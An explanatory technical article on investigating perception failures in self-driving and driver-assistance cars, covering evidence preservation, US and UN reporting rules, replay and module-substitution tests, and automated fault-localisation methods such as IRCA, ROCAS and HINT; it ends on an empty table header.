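# Root-cause analysis of perception failures in autonomous vehicles

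## What a perception failure is and what counts as its cause

A perception failure occurs when a car that drives itself or helps its driver gets something wrong about the road, such as missing a pedestrian, reporting a shadow as a truck, or misreading a speed limit. Root-cause analysis is the process of finding out why. The manufacturer's engineers do it, and after a serious crash so do official investigators, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States. The four recurring explanations are that the software learned from poor training data, that the tests before release missed a weakness, that something changed after release, and that somebody physically altered the object the car misread. Several of these can be true of one event, which is the main reason the analysis is difficult.

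### From a camera frame to a list of objects

The perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects, signs and free road. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes the system as a graph of modules, in which the output of one module becomes the input of the next. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) shows a typical system with ten modules between the raw sensor data and the finished list, so an error can start in many places.

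A camera frame arrives as a grid of pixel values. A detector, now usually a neural network, draws a rectangle around anything it finds (detection) and gives each rectangle a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign" (classification) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards rectangles that score below a threshold. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, sets that threshold at 0.20 for stop signs and stresses that the right value depends on the vehicle and its task. This step can therefore remove an object that the network detected with low confidence.

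Separate modules process the lidar data, grouping the points into clusters and estimating shapes. Fusion combines the results. In high-level fusion, each sensor's software first produces its own list of objects, and a later module merges the lists. Mid-level fusion merges features extracted from the data, and low-level fusion merges the raw data. Wang and colleagues study high-level fusion, which is widely used in open-source driving software. It also helps investigators, because the separate lists show which sensor missed the object. A tracker then links objects from frame to frame, so that a series of rectangles becomes one cyclist with a speed and a direction. The planning software uses the resulting list to choose when to brake or steer.

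A car may get the speed limit from a map as well as from signs its camera reads, and the two sources sometimes disagree. When they do, the Ford Mustang Mach-E's speed-assistance feature gives precedence to the camera, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

The detector is the part that learns, using road images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. During training, a program compares the network's output with the label and adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, so that the labelled class would score a little higher next time. No one gives the network a definition of a stop sign, so it uses whatever pixel patterns separated the labelled classes in training, which may be quite different from those a human driver uses. The network also computes a confidence score,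 commonly with a final step called softmax, which turns the raw score *z* of each class into a share of the total: *e^z* divided by the sum of *e^z* over all classes. If a sign with something stuck to it gets a raw score of 2 for "30" and 6 for "80", with every other class negligible, the confidence in "80" is *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + *e*²), or about 98%. This number measures only how far "80" outscored the other available classes, so it can be high even when the image resembles nothing in the training set.

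*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) states that about 80% of all detections with a confidence score of 0.8 should be correct. Because this requirement applies to an average, a model can meet it over a million ordinary signs and still be badly overconfident on a small slice, meaning a subset of cases that share a property, such as signs with tape on them.

### Faults, failures and triggering conditions

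Wang and colleagues reserve the word failure for the final wrong output of the perception system. A fault is a wrong output from one module inside it. Plenty of faults never become failures, since the lidar may supply the pedestrian that the camera missed. And a module can show a fault only because it received bad input from the module before it, which makes it a poor place to look for the origin. The same authors sort faults into four modes:

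- a missing obstacle
- a ghost obstacle, where the module reports something that does not exist
- a misclassification
- a parameter error, where the position, size or speed is off by more than a set amount

All four need a comparison with the ground truth, which is what was in the scene. Terminology in the field is loose. For example, Antonante and colleagues use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably.

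Deciding whether an output was wrong depends on having a precise requirement. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is useless as a requirement until it specifies the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. He writes the requirement as a contract stating that, for every input *i*, if the assumptions *A(i)* hold, the output must satisfy the guarantee *G*. The assumptions include the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. If a motorway system misses a tractor on a farm track, the output is still wrong, but it is more useful to ask why the system was running there.

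Detecting an object too late also counts as a perception failure. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt. If the detector first picks up a stop sign at 40 metres, the car can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one, even though the detector's output is the same.

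Perception failures often occur when nothing in the car is broken. Antonante and colleagues note that a network can execute exactly as its programmers intended and still give a wrong answer on input unlike its training data. The car industry covers such failures in a separate standard, ISO 21448. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) deals with hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance falls short, and leaves malfunctions to an older standard, ISO 26262. The NTSB report on the Mach-E concerns two crashes in 2024 in which cars running Ford's hands-free BlueCruise feature hit stationary vehicles with no recorded braking. Ford's spokesperson said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores (2026) reported for CNN in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes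 in 2024*. That can be true of a system that did not stop for a stationary vehicle, so an investigator who looks only for broken parts will stop too early.

Burton's causal chain fits these cases better. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the model with a latent weakness, called an insufficiency. A triggering condition in the scene, such as glare or tape on a sign, turns that weakness into a wrong output, or error. If later processing doesn't catch the error, it becomes a failure. An error requires both the insufficiency and its trigger, so a weak model can be in use for years without producing one if the trigger never occurs.

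Quality engineers add a term that Burton's chain lacks, the "escape point", for the check before release that should have caught the weakness but did not.

### When a human is supposed to be watching

What counts as the cause of a crash also depends on who was responsible for watching the road. The usual scale for assigning that role comes from the engineering body SAE International, and its latest edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). At Levels 1 and 2, the car supports a driver who must supervise continually. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At Level 3, a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction, while a Level 4 system needs no human driver within defined conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 (Božović, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, 2026). The scale assigns roles according to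 how the system is designed, so a Level 2 driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver.

The official findings follow this division. In one of the two Ford crashes, in San Antonio, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph struck a Honda standing in the centre lane and killed its driver. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation, and listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda only as a contributing factor. In Jiangxi in October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a stalled semi-trailer, and three people died. Chinese investigators also named the driver's overreliance and distraction as the primary causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The same article describes new mandatory standards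 under which Chinese carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. If either car had been a Level 4 taxi, investigators could hardly have treated the missed vehicle as secondary. Engineers need to explain the missed detection in both crashes, whichever cause the official finding puts first.

Sometimes perception has little to do with a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Associated Press). The crash might still have happened even if the software had identified every object correctly.

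In both Ford crashes, the car was travelling above 65 mph. Above that speed, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles *even if it detects them*. Ford chose this because signs and overpasses can register as stopped cars, and braking hard for an overpass is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking had no such speed cut-off, but it needed high confidence from camera and radar together, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence in such conditions. An observer at the roadside could not tell whether a car failed to detect the obstacle, which is a perception failure, or detected it and carried on by design, which is not.

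### The test of a cause

The basic counterfactual test is whether the failure would still have occurred if the candidate cause were removed and everything else stayed the same. Wang and colleagues state it as "If P does not exist, F will not exist", where F is the failure and P is the path of faults that led to it. In their experiments, they replace a suspect module's output with the correct one and observe whether the failure goes away.

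The test is known to miss causes when two modules each have an error that would be enough to produce the failure on its own. Correcting only one of them leaves the failure in place, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Wang and colleagues deal with this by treating the faults as a set, so that the failure disappears only when all of them are fixed. They also allow for faults that produce a failure only in combination, but report that they found no such case in the software they studied.

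A perception failure may have a single cause when only the modules are considered, but over the longer history of a product, several causes usually combine. A weakness in the system leads to a failure only if testing missed it and something later triggers it. The failure would not have happened without the weakness, the gap in testing and the trigger, so all three are causes under the counterfactual test, which does not rank them. Engineers disagree about whether any of them should be called the "root" cause.

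| Explanation | Its role | The counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Creates the weakness | Would the same model, trained on better data, have got this scene right? |
| Validation | Lets the weakness through | Would an adequate test have kept this version off the road? |
| Change after release | Alters the conditions or the software | Would the system have coped before the change? |
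| Deliberate manipulation | Supplies the trigger | Would the system have read the unaltered object correctly? |

Validation differs from the other categories because a missing test does not itself make the output wrong. The network would have misread the sign on a test track too, but a better test can keep that network from reaching customers. Change after release is also a broad category. It includes drift, which is a fall in performance because the world, sensors, maps or software changed. One kind of drift is a regression, in which a later software version fails on a case that an earlier version handled correctly.

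It is unclear whether deliberate manipulation should be treated separately from other causes. Tape that a vandal sticks on a sign can produce the same pixels and the same error as tape left over from an old poster. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, but it is debatable whether a strip of tape counts as one. Burton lists sensitivity to deliberately misleading inputs as a robustness issue, alongside lighting and sensor noise.

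### An invented case: the taped sign

In this invented example, a car has speed assistance that adjusts its cruising speed to the posted limit. It passes the same 30 km/h sign every weekday and reads it as 30. One night it installs a software update. The next morning it reads the sign as 80 and starts to accelerate, and the driver brakes. A photograph from that afternoon shows a strip of dark tape down the left side of the 3 that makes it look like an 8, but nobody knows when the tape was put there.

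An engineer who suspects the training data would say that the network was trained on thousands of clean signs and hardly any damaged ones, so it learned to tell a 3 from an 8 by the gaps on the left, which the tape covered. The old version may well have had the same weakness if it was trained on the same images.

Someone looking at validation would ask what the release tests contained. The tests may have included no damaged signs, or they may have included a few hundred, with an excellent overall average hiding the poor results on them.

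The timing makes the update the first thing to suspect. If the tape had been there for weeks and the old software still reported 30, this is a regression. Even so, the new network may not be the cause. The update might have changed the rule for disagreements between camera and map, from trusting the map to trusting the camera, as Ford does. In that case the camera could have been misreading the sign for weeks while the system used the map's value instead.

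Someone may instead have put the tape on the sign to fool cars, which researchers have shown is possible with some models. If the tape went up on the night of the update, the timing may be a coincidence, and the old software might also have read the sign as 80 that morning. To find out, investigators need to know when the tape went up and how the old software reads the taped sign, which the photograph doesn't show.

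## Securing the records and reconstructing what the vehicle perceived

On the first day after the taped-sign incident, investigators may be able to find out when the tape went up and how the old software reads the sign, but a week later they may be unable to find out either. The car passes the sign every weekday, so its camera probably filmed it the morning before, but the car may soon record over that footage. A road crew that notices the tape will also peel it off or replace the sign.

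### What to preserve

Investigators first secure the raw sensor data, including the camera frames, lidar points and radar returns as they reached the software. Engineers need the same input to reproduce the failure later. Video compressed for human viewers is a poor substitute because compression removes fine detail that people don't notice but a neural network may have used.

Investigators also need the output of every module. If the log holds only the final object list and a pedestrian is missing from it, they can't tell whether the detector missed her entirely or detected her with a confidence just below the threshold. Engineers would fix these two faults in different ways.

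Investigators use timestamps to line up data from different sensors. Calibration data describes where each sensor sits on the car and which way it points. If a camera's recorded angle is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side of its true position. A garage that replaces the windscreen and recalibrates the camera behind it erases the evidence of such an error.

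The driving software, neural network model and map may each have their own version number. Investigators should record all three, since a manufacturer can update them at different times, and should prevent the car from installing updates after the event.

The file should also include alerts to the driver and remote-assistance messages. In some driverless services, a worker in a control room can send guidance when a car's software cannot interpret a scene. If the worker replied that the lane was clear, the car may have driven on for that reason, even though its perception system had detected the obstacle.

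The training and test sets are easy to overlook because they seem permanent, but manufacturers keep adding to them. A natural and sensible response to a failure is to add the scene that caused it. Unless someone kept a copy of both sets, with their labels, as they stood at release, nobody can later establish what data the failed model learned from or which tests it passed.

Finally, investigators should measure the sign or other object in place, photograph it from the height of the car's camera in similar light, and then remove and store it.

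### What an ordinary crash recorder leaves out

Many cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves a few measurements around a crash. It typically records only when the impact is severe enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no recording, as Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report by the British transport consultancy TRL. The recorder also won't save anything if the car misreads a sign and the driver brakes in time to avoid a crash.

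Chen and Hynd helped specify a newer device, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which they compare to an aircraft's black box. It logs when the automated system was in control, asked a human to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a severe fault. Such an event also starts a more detailed recording of the operator's inputs and the conditions around the car.

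Investigators can use a DSSAD to establish who was driving and how the car responded. It is less useful for explaining why a network read a 3 as an 8, because that requires the camera frame and the network's scores. The TRL team sorted the possible data into "must haves" and "nice to haves" and weighed investigators' needs against the burden on manufacturers, so even a good DSSAD will hold only some of the data needed for the previous section's four explanations.

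How often a recorder takes a reading also matters. In 2026, a UN working group chose ten readings a second over two for the next stage of rules on ordinary event data recorders, despite industry objections about the burden, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. A September paper from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, deals with yaw rate, how fast a car rotates as seen from above. GlobalAutoRegs reports that recording yaw rate ten times a second cuts timing uncertainty from 500 to 100 milliseconds. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in the San Antonio crash, a car covers nearly 17 metres in 500 milliseconds and just over 3 metres in 100.

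### Duties to record and to report

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to fit a DSSAD and make safety-relevant data available for oversight. It gives the start date as about a month after adoption, but a named UN official in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by The Korea Herald, expects January 2027, which is the safer date to use. The regulations do not cover driver assistance, so they would not have required a DSSAD in either of the Fords the NTSB investigated.

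The version for countries that recognise each other's approvals is UN Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on recorders agreed to make visual images a mandatory item while the regulation was still a draft, and that amendments in June then changed the data-recording specifications again. Investigators should therefore rely on the adopted text rather than the drafts.

The United States voted for a parallel version under a different agreement. Before the vote, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, was asking for comments on how its position might relate to any future American rules. For now, its main source on crashes of this kind is mandatory reporting under its current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

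Under the order, in force since 16 June 2025, a company must report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. The deadline depends on the harm and on the level of automation:

- For any system from Level 2 up, the company has five days from learning of the crash if somebody died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed.
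- For automated systems (Levels 3 to 5), it also has five days if a tow truck removed any of the vehicles.
- For automated systems only, it must report most lesser crashes with property damage by the middle of the following month.

According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, in which the agency seeks to extend the reporting for three years, earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required them to report tow-away crashes for Level 2 cars too. Now, if a Level 2 car misjudges a barrier, hits it and has to be towed, nobody has to report the crash if no airbag deployed and nobody was hit or taken to hospital.

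NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days anyway. That is a fair point about the agency's workload, but it doesn't affect how quickly evidence disappears. None of the order's three requests requires companies to preserve sensor data.

### A real evidence list

NHTSA asks for much more once it suspects a defect. On 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a response due by 12 August. The investigation covers nine known crashes and concerns whether Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 system, detects when glare, fog or dust is impairing its cameras and warns the driver in time. The table pairs some of the requests with the questions about causes that they could help settle.

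| What NHTSA requested | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| FSD version and firmware in each crashed car, and whether two named updates were installed | Did the failure follow a change in the software, or happen before a fix arrived? |
| Time from an obscured view to its recognition, to an alert, and to disengagement | Did the system notice too late, or notice in time and warn too late? |
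| Annotated and unannotated video, a recreation of the driver's display, and the planned path | Did the system miss the object, or detect it and drive on? |
| Event data recorder files and logs of the messages between the car's control units | What did the driver and the car do, and when? |
| The definition of "regressions", any earlier definitions, and comparisons between versions | Did a later version do worse than an earlier one? |
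| Maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Could the system have recognised the object in time even at its best? |
| Size of the training, validation and test sets for the poor-visibility detector, and the number of fog, glare and dust cases in each | Did the model learn from such scenes, and did anyone test it on them? |
| Changes made to reduce false braking, with counts of correct and wrong detections | Did a cure for false alarms produce more misses? |

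Annotated video has the system's detections drawn on it. Investigators also want the unannotated video, so they can decide what was in the scene before they see what the software reported.

In its request about "regressions", NHTSA notes that Tesla frequently uses the word as a metric in internal documents, and asks whether the formula has changed over time. The answer matters because if Tesla had narrowed the definition between two versions, the count could have fallen even if the software had not improved.

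The detection distances are most useful when compared with the car's stopping distance at the speed it was travelling. If glare had cut the detection distance below the stopping distance, investigators don't need to look for another fault to explain the collision.

NHTSA also asked for the creation date, authors and modification history of each document. Investigators can use these to separate what Tesla's engineers knew before a crash from what they worked out afterwards.

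Some of Tesla's answers to NHTSA will be weaker evidence than others. For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether a later change in how camera signals are processed would have improved detection. This is the right counterfactual to test, but the result will be Tesla's own estimate unless somebody else can run the test. NHTSA also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that should trigger the poor-visibility warning. Ten images will show investigators roughly what Tesla counted as glare, but they are too few to establish how accurate the labels are. Even if all ten labels are right, up to about 26% of the full set could be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level (because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05).

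The requests in the letter cover only poor visibility, not altered signs. For the taped sign, an investigator would also need the sign itself, its maintenance history and the speed limit stored in the map.

### How the record goes wrong

A car has limited storage, so a system that films continuously eventually overwrites old footage unless an event triggers a save. In the taped-sign case, there was no collision, the airbags did not deploy, and no reporting rule applied. The driver drove on to work, and the car recorded new video over the old. Near misses like this one are valuable because the car and the sign both survive intact, but somebody has to request the data the same day.

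A road crew may replace the damaged sign before investigators arrive, since prompt replacement is good maintenance. A photograph of the sign shows the outline of the tape but not how the tape reflects headlights at night. If the sign is already gone, investigators can ask the road crew for it and for the work order. They can also ask the vehicle manufacturer for images from other cars that passed the sign, which may show what day the tape appeared.

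NHTSA's order lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. In October 2025, two Teslas with driver assistance engaged stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and both drivers died when other vehicles hit them from behind. Tesla redacted all three fields in both reports, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026, The Next Web). Each car could have stopped for an obstacle that wasn't there, or deliberately because the driver failed to respond to warnings. Outsiders can't tell which from the public versions, but NHTSA receives the full text.

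Even the fields that stay public need careful reading. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a road in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, while Tesla's report to NHTSA gives the driver-assistance status as "Verified Engaged", according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, an article for the news site Electrek. The two accounts are compatible because, under the order, "engaged" covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before the crash, as well as attempts to switch it on that the car rejected. Only the detailed log can establish whether the driver or the system was steering when the car left its lane.

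Investigators usually look for similar crashes to find out whether a failure is part of a pattern, but poor labels can mislead them. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period it examined. A search for "glare" will miss any crash that nobody tagged that way, but investigators can also search by facts that do not depend on a tag. For example, they can calculate from the time, the place and the car's heading whether the driver was facing a low sun.

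Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated ones, or vice versa. NHTSA is working with them to correct the data. Anyone who counts crashes by type across several years should allow for these errors.

### Building the timeline

Once the records are secure, investigators combine them into a frame-by-frame timeline of what was present, what the system detected and what the car did. They should establish what was present before looking at the detections, mainly because people who already know what the software reported tend to see the same thing in the images.

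1. Put every record on one clock. Hard braking is a good reference point, since it appears in the brake log, the motion sensors and the video. Note how much uncertainty remains after matching them.
2. Establish the ground truth. Someone who has not seen the system's output goes through the raw frames and marks each relevant object, its position, and the first frame in which a person could recognise it.
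3. Add each module's output for the same frames, including detections that fell below the threshold. Where the log has a gap, write "no record", so that nobody later takes it for "no detection".
4. Add the planned path, braking and acceleration, alerts, remote messages, and the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel.
5. Calculate the last moment at which the car could have avoided the harm, given its speed and the road surface.
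6. Find the earliest frame in which a module's output differs from the ground truth.

For the taped sign, with invented figures and a car travelling at 30 km/h, a shortened timeline might look like this:

| Time | Distance to sign | What was present | Camera's reading | Map's value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 40 m | Taped 30 sign, too small to read | No sign | 30 | Car holds 30 km/h |
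| 1.2 s | 30 m | Taped 30 sign, readable | "80", confidence 0.15, discarded | 30 | Car holds 30 km/h |
| 2.4 s | 20 m | Taped 30 sign, readable | "80", confidence 0.62, kept | 30 | Speed limit in use changes to 80 |
| 2.6 s | 18 m | Taped 30 sign, readable | "80", confidence 0.70, kept | 30 | Car accelerates |
| 3.6 s | About 10 m | Taped 30 sign, readable | "80", confidence 0.91, kept | 30 | Driver brakes |

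The speed limit in use was correct until 2.4 seconds, but the network was already misreading the 3 as an 8 at 1.2 seconds. Its confidence was low at that point, which kept the error out of the final output. The map had the correct value throughout, so the investigators also have to examine the rule that gave the camera priority over the map. If the car had logged only the speed limit in use, they would know that it changed from 30 to 80 but not which part of the system was responsible.

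## Finding which part of the system went wrong

The timeline shows investigators the first frame in which a module's output was wrong. That error may not have caused the failure, because another sensor may have made up for it and a different module may have made the critical error later. To find out which error caused the failure, engineers rerun the software and change one thing at a time.

### Replaying the failure

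Replay means running recorded sensor data through the software again to see whether the failure recurs. Engineers load the software version, network, map and calibration that the car was using, feed in the raw frames and compare the new output with the log. If the same pedestrian goes missing again, they have a failure they can experiment on. (They can also replay the recording through an older software version, which is a test for changes after release.)

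If the pedestrian appears in a replay, the software may still be at fault, possibly because of timing. The modules in a car run in parallel and pass each other messages, and on a busy computer a lidar message may arrive 100 milliseconds late. Fusion may then pair a camera frame with an older lidar scan. At 30 mph the car moves 1.3 metres in that time, so the two sensors' data on the pedestrian may not line up. In the replay, a fast workstation delivers the message promptly and the failure disappears. Engineers can reduce this problem by delivering each message at its logged arrival time during replay.

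Results can also vary between runs because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. This rarely matters, but if the threshold is 0.20, a detection that scores 0.2001 on one run and 0.1999 on the next passes only the first time.

Repeating a test in a simulator can also give different results. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) describes repeated runs in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, that varied significantly despite identical starting conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such variation to physics calculations, image rendering and programs running concurrently. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving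 scenarios run in CARLA were potentially "flaky", meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on another.

Reproducing an intermittent failure usually takes more replays than people expect. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three replays won't reproduce it. It takes 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The third problem is that a recorded scene cannot react to the car. Suppose engineers correct the detector and the car brakes 20 metres earlier. The recording still shows the car approaching the pedestrian at the old speed, so the software receives images that the corrected car would not have captured. A cyclist who swerved because the car came too close will swerve again, even if the corrected car would have kept its distance. Replay can show what the perception system would have reported up to the point where the car's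 behaviour would have changed, but it can't show whether the car would have avoided the crash. To test that, engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, where the car can take a new path. The simulator's images are artificial, though, and may lack the glare or worn paint that caused the misreading.

### Replacing one module's output

Once engineers can reproduce the failure reliably, they can start substitution tests. They replace one module's output with the correct output, run the later modules as normal, and see whether the failure disappears.

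In this invented example, a pedestrian stands beside a parked van 15 metres ahead. The camera detector finds only the van. The lidar software groups the pedestrian's points with the van's, so it also lists a single object. Fusion passes on the van and the tracker follows it. The engineers don't know it yet, but fusion also has a rule that discards any camera detection without a lidar cluster of its own. They run the recording six times:

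| What the engineers correct | Fusion's output | Tracker's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Van | Van |
| Camera output | Van | Van |
| Fusion output | Van and pedestrian | Van and pedestrian |
| Fusion rule | Van | Van |
| Camera output and fusion rule | Van and pedestrian | Van and pedestrian |
| Lidar output | Van and unknown object | Van and unknown object |

When the engineers corrected the tracker's input so that fusion supplied the pedestrian, the tracker followed her properly, so the error came from an earlier stage. Correcting the tracker's output would not have shown this, because the tracker is the last stage and the final list would have been right whether or not the tracker was at fault.

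Correcting the camera's output alone makes no difference because fusion discards the new detection. An engineer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the camera was not at fault. Repairing the fusion rule alone also fails because the camera output still doesn't include the pedestrian. Making both corrections fixes the failure. Separating the pedestrian from the van in the lidar output also fixes it without any other change, so the team has a choice of repairs.

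Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Two pedestrians were clearly visible in the camera image and the lidar points, but the system reported neither pedestrian. Correcting the camera detector's output did not help, because the fusion step ignored it. When the researchers corrected both detectors' outputs, the system reported the pedestrians.

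A perfect substitute detection can make the test too easy. If an engineer inserts a box with exact edges and a confidence of 1.0, fusion receives better input than a real detector would provide. Fusion may pass the test and later drop an ordinary correct detection with a confidence of 0.6. A fairer substitute has the small errors and typical confidence of the detector's correct pedestrian detections.

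Intermittent failures need repeated runs here too. If a failure occurs in six out of ten runs, three clean runs after a substitution would still happen by chance about 6% of the time.

In the taped-sign case, the car would have kept using the 30 limit if the camera's reading had been corrected from 80 to 30, or if the map had taken priority over the camera. Because either change would have prevented the failure, the test doesn't show which one the manufacturer should make.

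### Automating the search

With ten modules, there are 1,023 combinations of outputs that an engineer could replace. Wang and colleagues automated the search in a method called interventional root cause analysis (IRCA), which needed about three replacements and under five minutes per failure on real faults. It works as follows:

1. Record every module's output and compare it with the ground truth. Give each module a four-digit code for the four fault modes: missing obstacle, ghost obstacle, misclassification and parameter error. The code 0011, for example, means a misclassification and a parameter error.
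2. Draw a graph of which module feeds which. An error can only travel downstream, so the graph rules out many explanations before any test.
3. Go to a point where branches meet, such as fusion, and correct the output of the incoming branch with the fewest modules behind it. If the merged result becomes right, keep that branch and prune the others. If it stays wrong, prune that branch and mark the fusion module as a cause.
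4. Split the remaining chain in half and correct all the outputs in the upstream half. If the failure persists, the downstream half contains a cause, so split it again. Then examine the upstream half separately, judging it by its own last output, because a fault further down could hide any improvement.
5. Translate the codes of the guilty modules back into fault modes.

In Autoware, another open-source driving system, modules publish their results as messages that other modules subscribe to. To replace a result, IRCA publishes a corrected message in place of the original, at the same rate so the substitution does not disturb the timing.

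The researchers tested IRCA in CARLA on seven groups of real faults that developers had reported to the Autoware Foundation. Its average F1 score was 95.39%, compared with 74.99% for the best of three rival methods. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged modules that were faulty) and recall (the share of faulty modules that were flagged).

The 95.39% figure depends on generous scoring. Several different repairs may fix one failure, as with the pedestrian and the van, and the researchers compared IRCA's answer with whichever correct answer it most resembled. When they required every faulty module on every path, the score for the pipeline that combines camera and lidar fell from 97.47% to 78.32%. IRCA is therefore good at finding a repair that would work, but less good at listing everything that is wrong.

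The researchers also tested IRCA on faults they injected. Its recall was 97.50% with one injected fault and 89.83% with several, so it missed about a tenth of the faulty modules in the harder test. The injected faults are a useful addition because all seven groups of real faults led to missing obstacles, with no ghosts or misclassifications in the final output. The team kept only issues it could reproduce, so the scores are weak evidence of how well IRCA handles failures that don't recur on replay, which are often the hardest to investigate.

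In one real case, IRCA found that Autoware missed a truck partly because developers had set a maximum-size filter too low for trucks, which is much easier to fix than a badly trained network. In another, a car stopped in front of an uphill ramp. IRCA found no cause in the object-recognition modules, and the developers confirmed that the planning software was reading the raw lidar points as well as the finished object list, and treated the points from the ramp as an obstacle.

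The method's main limitation is that it needs the ground truth. A simulator supplies this automatically, but after a real crash investigators have to establish it by hand. In a field test with a real car, the researchers relied on the observations of a person on site. This is manageable for a traffic cone 10 metres ahead, but much harder for a person falling off a car bonnet at night.

IRCA also assumes that any one fault on a path is enough to keep the failure going, so it does not cover faults that cause a failure only in combination.

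### Methods that start from other evidence

Investigators often lack the correct output for every module. Three other methods avoid that requirement, and each of them answers a slightly different question.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it. It then makes the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, such as removing a vehicle. This identifies the trigger and provides a matching run without an accident. ROCAS compares the messages in the two runs and looks for the module whose output first diverges by more than the usual noise. Finally, it changes that module's settings until the accident no longer happens in the original scene. Throughout, the car has to drive almost as it did before, since otherwise ROCAS could prevent any accident by leaving the car parked.

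In one case, a research system called LAV made an emergency stop in a roundabout. A red truck ahead looked a little like a red traffic light, so the network that estimated whether the car should brake gave a probability of about 0.2, above the braking threshold of 0.1. The car no longer stopped when the researchers either removed the truck or raised the threshold to 0.5.

ROCAS therefore identifies the threshold as the misconfiguration. This is a reasonable lead, but a threshold of 0.5 might also make the car ignore a real red light that scores 0.4, and the network would still confuse trucks with traffic lights. ROCAS searches only among settings, so any internal cause it finds will be a setting.

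*ACAV* (2024) searches recordings of accidents for the events that caused them. It found causal events in 103 of 110 recordings from Apollo. The researchers also tested it on 1,206 recordings from systems in which they had planted specific faults, and they report that it identified the causal events correctly. The second test is stronger evidence because the researchers already knew the causes.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, the newest of the three. HINT uses language models to propose which module might be responsible and to check each proposal against the recording. It then uses them to find the faulty function by comparing what the design documents require with what the code does. HINT saves a lot of time by not rerunning the simulation, but this also means it infers its answer from the records without an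 experiment to confirm it.

HINT chose the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs (88.9%). None of those bugs, and none of the 63 faults that the researchers injected, was in perception, so HINT is still untested on failures such as a missed pedestrian or a misread sign. Zheng and colleagues say that extending HINT to perception would require reproducible failures with reliable annotations. They also assume that a single module is mainly responsible for each failure.

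| Method | Input | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
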